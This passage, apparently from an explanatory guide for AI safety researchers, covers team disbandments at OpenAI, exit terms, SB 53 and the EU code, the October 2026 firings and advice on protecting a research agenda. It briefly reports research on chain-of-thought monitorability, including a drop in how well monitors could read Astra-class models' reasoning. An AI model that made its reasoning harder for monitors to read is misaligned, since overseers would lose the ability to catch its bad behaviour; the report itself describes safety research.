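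After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, was changing the paperwork, and that former employees who were worried could come to him. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the clause bound both sides.

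There is some evidence that people who leave and speak out no longer lose their shares. Sutskever still held a stake worth about $7 billion when he testified, WIRED reported, and parts of his testimony hurt Altman. But his case is unusual, and a court can compel testimony whatever a contract says, so a researcher with an offer still needs to read the current agreement.

California has since added some legal protection through SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law's whistleblower protections, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, cover employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. They probably wouldn't help an employee who told a reporter that the team's compute budget was too small.

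### Stronger commitments

OpenAI could have made a much better promise in 2023 with little extra burden. It could have guaranteed the team at least 1.25 of the table's units every quarter, reported the amount to the board, and agreed to publish any shortfall within a month. That comes to the same 5% a year as the middle reading, but the team would have known by October 2023 whether the company was keeping its promise.

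Labs can reasonably object to promises this rigid, because nobody knows in advance how much compute a research program can use well. OpenAI said at the launch that it expected its priorities to "evolve substantially". A lab could meet most of this objection by guaranteeing the team a minimum amount of compute and letting it return what it doesn't need.

Laws and company rules now create commitments with better enforcement, but none of the ones below protects a particular team or research agenda.

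| Commitment | Quantity | Schedule | Enforcer | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 compute promise | 20% of an unpublished total | Four years, no milestones | None | Bad publicity |
| California's SB 53 | None for staff or compute | Framework must stay current | State attorney general | Civil penalty |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" resources, no figure | Continuing | European Commission | Possible fines under the AI Act |
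| A lab's own safety framework | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Usually before release | Mainly the lab itself | Bad publicity, and a penalty where SB 53 applies |
| Board safety committee | None known for staffing | None known | The board | Executives' jobs, in theory |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It is "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Large developers must publish and keep current a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a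 company that WIRED valued at $850 billion.

SB 53 sets no minimum number of safety staff, so a lab could disband its safety team and still comply if other people carried out its framework. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A lab that wrote its safety team's duties and independence into the framework would therefore have to explain publicly why it removed them. This is probably the most useful thing SB 53 offers a safety team, and it depends entirely on what the lab chooses to write.

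The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to keep safety work staffed. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to put particular people in charge of managing the most serious risks and to give them appropriate staff, money and compute. The code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines. A regulator could object if nobody was left to do the work, but it would have much more trouble showing that 15 people were too few. The company could also satisfy the code by giving the same duties to a different group.

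The labs' own safety frameworks likewise protect functions. OpenAI still applied its Preparedness Framework to Astra in August 2026, regardless of what had happened to the Preparedness team. Long-range research like Superalignment's is more vulnerable because no release has to wait for it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified in 2026 that members of the dissolved teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted, and left, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

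A board can in principle do more than any regulator, because it can replace the chief executive. Salib pointed out that OpenAI's nonprofit board was unusually strong on paper, because most of its members had no financial stake in the company and their main duty was to ensure safe AGI. When that board fired the chief executive in November 2023, he and the staff got the decision reversed, and the members most concerned with safety left the board.

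Boards also depend on executives for information. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who resigned, said in a deposition that the board had seriously doubted whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. It is not publicly known whether Kolter's safety committee approved the July 2026 changes to Preparedness or heard about them beforehand.

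## How researchers can protect their research agendas

A researcher whose team is disbanded loses much less if the work can continue elsewhere. That depends on the research agenda's portability, which is how much of it the researcher can lawfully continue after leaving the company. Departing researchers keep their skills, published methods, reputation and collaborators, but lose access to unreleased models, compute and confidential results, along with any influence over releases.

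Confidentiality agreements usually outlast the job, so a former employee can build on a method the company has published but not on an unpublished result, even one of their own. California law voids almost all non-compete clauses, so researchers there can move straight to a rival. English courts will enforce reasonable ones, so someone joining a lab in London should check the contract for one.

Portability also affects whether joining is worthwhile. In the earlier break-even figures, everything after the team's end had no value. Suppose instead that a researcher whose team ends can then do half as much each year as someone who worked outside all along. Over five years at OpenAI's estimated rate of disbanding, a year inside would have to be worth about 1.7 years outside for joining to break even, down from 2.3. At the pooled rate, the figure falls only from 1.3 to 1.1, so portability matters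 most at a lab that reorganizes often.

### AGI Readiness

On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced in a single post that he was leaving OpenAI and that his team was ending. He had spent more than six years at the company and was advising its executives and board on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. His teams had started the program in which outside experts probe OpenAI's models for weaknesses and led work on the company's first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

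In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving, which he found hard to rank. First, he lacked time to work on several topics he thought important, and OpenAI's prominence made it hard for him to publish on all of them. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable and had helped write the company's policies, but the constraints had "become too much". Second, he wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. Third, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

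Brundage seems to have left OpenAI on good terms. A spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision to do policy research outside industry, NBC DFW reported. But Fortune noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research. Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. If a board member could face such pressure, a junior researcher could reasonably expect some too.

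OpenAI dispersed the team. The team's economics group, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had also disbanded by February 2026. Anyone who followed those projects would have lost two teams in about 16 months.

Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards. She had joined in 2021 and worked on tests for dangerous abilities, rules for AI agents and whether AI systems could be sentient. In a farewell message she thanked OpenAI for supporting "neglected, slightly weird" policy research and said she couldn't see a place to continue it there. Other teams at OpenAI were already testing for dangerous abilities, so that part of her work probably could have continued, but there was no obvious team to take on her work on AI sentience. A company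 can easily reassign someone who works in an established field, but research on an unusual question may depend on the support of one manager.

Brundage's decision to leave coincided with the end of his team, so it is hard to tell which caused the other, though the result for Campbell was the same either way. He didn't list the team's break-up among his reasons for leaving, so OpenAI may have ended the team because its head was leaving. But he wrote that the economics group had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", which suggests that the team was already breaking up.

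Although Brundage left OpenAI, he still thought that many or most people with the chance to work there should take it, especially for safety and security work. He thought policy research belongs outside more often than safety and security work does. His own agenda was highly portable. He expected to lose some inside information about the newest models but thought enough was public for his purposes.

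### Where Superalignment's questions went

Jan Leike's agenda needed large models and a lot of compute, so he took it to another frontier lab, joining Anthropic in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI. His team there works on scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check), training strong models with weaker supervisors, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

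The second of these topics continues the experiments that Superalignment published in December 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The co-authors included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the 2023 paper. OpenAI had set Superalignment the goal of building an automated alignment researcher, so this project at a rival continued two parts of the old team's agenda.

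OpenAI also kept working on some of the Superalignment team's questions. In mid-2024 it published work on models trained to find bugs in code written by other models, a form of scalable oversight, with Leike still among the co-authors. Later it invested in chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well an observer can catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning. Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI to work on this and helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in models of the Astra class. The aim is close to Superalignment's, but the method is newer, and Korbak had not been on the old team.

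Work on Superalignment's questions continued fairly well after the team was disbanded, partly because the field considered them important and two rich companies wanted answers. Leike's path is a poor guide for most researchers, because he was well known and any lab would have considered hiring him. Moving to Anthropic didn't free him from a company's priorities either. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that also trains Claude, the company's AI assistant, and designs Claude's persona.

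### Three dismissals and a resignation

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

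The company gave no details in public. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't link the firings to any outside group. The three denied wrongdoing in a letter of 8 October to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups. Their accounts differ from one another:

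- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
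- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI hasn't named any document that anyone shared improperly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone beyond their mandates, and that Korbak made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. But they didn't claim that he had written approval for each exchange. They also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information, though OpenAI hasn't publicly accused them of that.

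A researcher who wants outside collaborators needs written rules about what to share and with whom, whether Korbak's account or OpenAI's is accurate. If Korbak is right, a researcher can lose a job over contact with an auditor the company itself invited. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people misjudged what was allowed, or ignored the limits. Wang's case, by her own account, had nothing to do with collaborators.

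The dismissals also show which research is portable. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability with people from across the industry, and two of them were its lead authors. They can still use everything in that paper, but Korbak's findings about Astra remain with OpenAI unless the company publishes them.

David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the first report of the firings. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and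 slow planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch had reported no connection between his resignation and the firings.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply lists measures, while Robinson's complaint was about pace and culture. But OpenAI does have one good piece of evidence on its side, which is that it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

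### What each protective measure would have done

**Early publication** probably protects an agenda best relative to its drawbacks. Superalignment published its weak-supervision experiments about five months before OpenAI disbanded it, so Leike could lawfully build on them at a rival. Brundage's team was still developing a framework for describing levels of AI when he left, and he could only hope that OpenAI would publish a paper on it with him. Publishing early takes weeks of writing for each paper, gives competitors the idea and sometimes means releasing weaker results. Early publication is the wrong choice for findings that would mainly help attackers.

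**Written publication terms** make early publication more dependable. A useful clause would set a deadline for the company's review, limit refusals to grounds such as trade secrets and security, and name someone to hear appeals. It would have given Timnit Gebru a stronger position when Google asked her to withdraw her paper. Brundage would have gained less, because part of his difficulty was the attention that anything from OpenAI attracts. A candidate who asks for such a clause has less bargaining power left to negotiate pay, and the company may refuse a junior candidate. The clause also can't stop a company from firing the researcher for some other stated reason.

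**Approved outside co-authors** can finish work that an insider can't. Google had no authority over Gebru's academic co-authors, and their paper appeared in March 2021. The October 2026 dismissals show that this measure is dangerous when the approval is vague. A researcher should get written permission that names the people and the kinds of material, and ask again when the project changes. Getting permission slows the work and may keep the most interesting results out of it. Joint work on models that anyone can download avoids most of the problem.

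**A second internal sponsor** might have saved some of Superalignment's compute after Ilya Sutskever lost his standing in November 2023. If two sponsors each had a 40% chance of leaving within two years, and their departures were unrelated, there would be a 16% chance of losing both. But departures at OpenAI have looked related. Johannes Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal both left in July 2026, and CTech also listed the departure of the company's ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, after about a year. The second sponsor should therefore work in a different part of the company, such as security. Winning that person over takes time, and they will probably want some say in the agenda.

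**Work that release decisions depend on** is the hardest for a company to drop, as OpenAI's continued testing of Astra suggests. Superalignment would have had a stronger claim on compute if a launch had needed its results. The protection comes from a launch having to wait for the work. Being close to products isn't enough, since Microsoft's ethics staff worked with product designers and still lost their team in two steps. But release work can protect a researcher's job at the expense of their agenda. Robinson's reports accompanied repeated launches, and he left saying that the sprint between them left too little room for care. A researcher with a long-range agenda could agree to spend a fixed share of the week on release work and treat any growth in that share as a warning.

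**Savings and an outside offer** don't protect the team, but they make every other loss easier to bear. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out after a single meeting, which left no time to arrange another job. Campbell planned to take a break and talk with people before choosing her next role, which few people can do without savings. Savings also let a researcher refuse a transfer to product work. Saving means spending less now, and leaving often means giving up equity that hasn't vested. Most offers expire within weeks, so an ongoing relationship with a university or nonprofit is more realistic than an offer that stays open. Researchers on an American H-1B visa need that relationship more than most, because the visa usually allows only 60 days to find a new employer after a job ends.

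It makes sense for most researchers to build savings first, then publish early and get outside contacts approved in writing. Publication terms and a second sponsor are worth pursuing for anyone senior enough to get them. Release work suits researchers who would be happy doing it anyway.

### Questions to ask before accepting

A candidate has the most influence between receiving an offer and signing it. Recruiters may not know the answers to these questions, so it is better to ask the head of the team and at least one former member.

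| Question | Failure behind it | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the team if its head leaves? | AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left | "We'd find everyone a role," with no deputy or plan of work |
| Who besides the head can secure the team's budget? | Superalignment relied on Sutskever | One name, or two people who report to the same executive |
| How much compute did the team request last quarter, and how much did it get? | Superalignment never got clear metrics for its 20% | A promise about the future, or a percentage of an unstated total |
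| Who can block a paper, on what grounds and by what date? | Google's demand to Gebru; Brundage's limits on publishing | "Case by case," with no deadline or appeal |
| If I leave, what happens to my unfinished papers? | Brundage's unpublished framework | Nobody can name a former employee who published one |
| Who approves sharing with outside researchers, and do they do it in writing? | The dispute over Korbak and Balesni | "Use your judgment," or rules that are still in draft |
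| Which launches waited for this team's work last year, and how much of its time did launches take? | Microsoft's closure; Robinson's complaint about the pace | None, or nearly all of its time |
| Who left in the past year, and can I speak to them and read the exit agreement? | The AGI safety departures of 2024 and OpenAI's old exit terms | A refusal, or former staff who say they can't talk |
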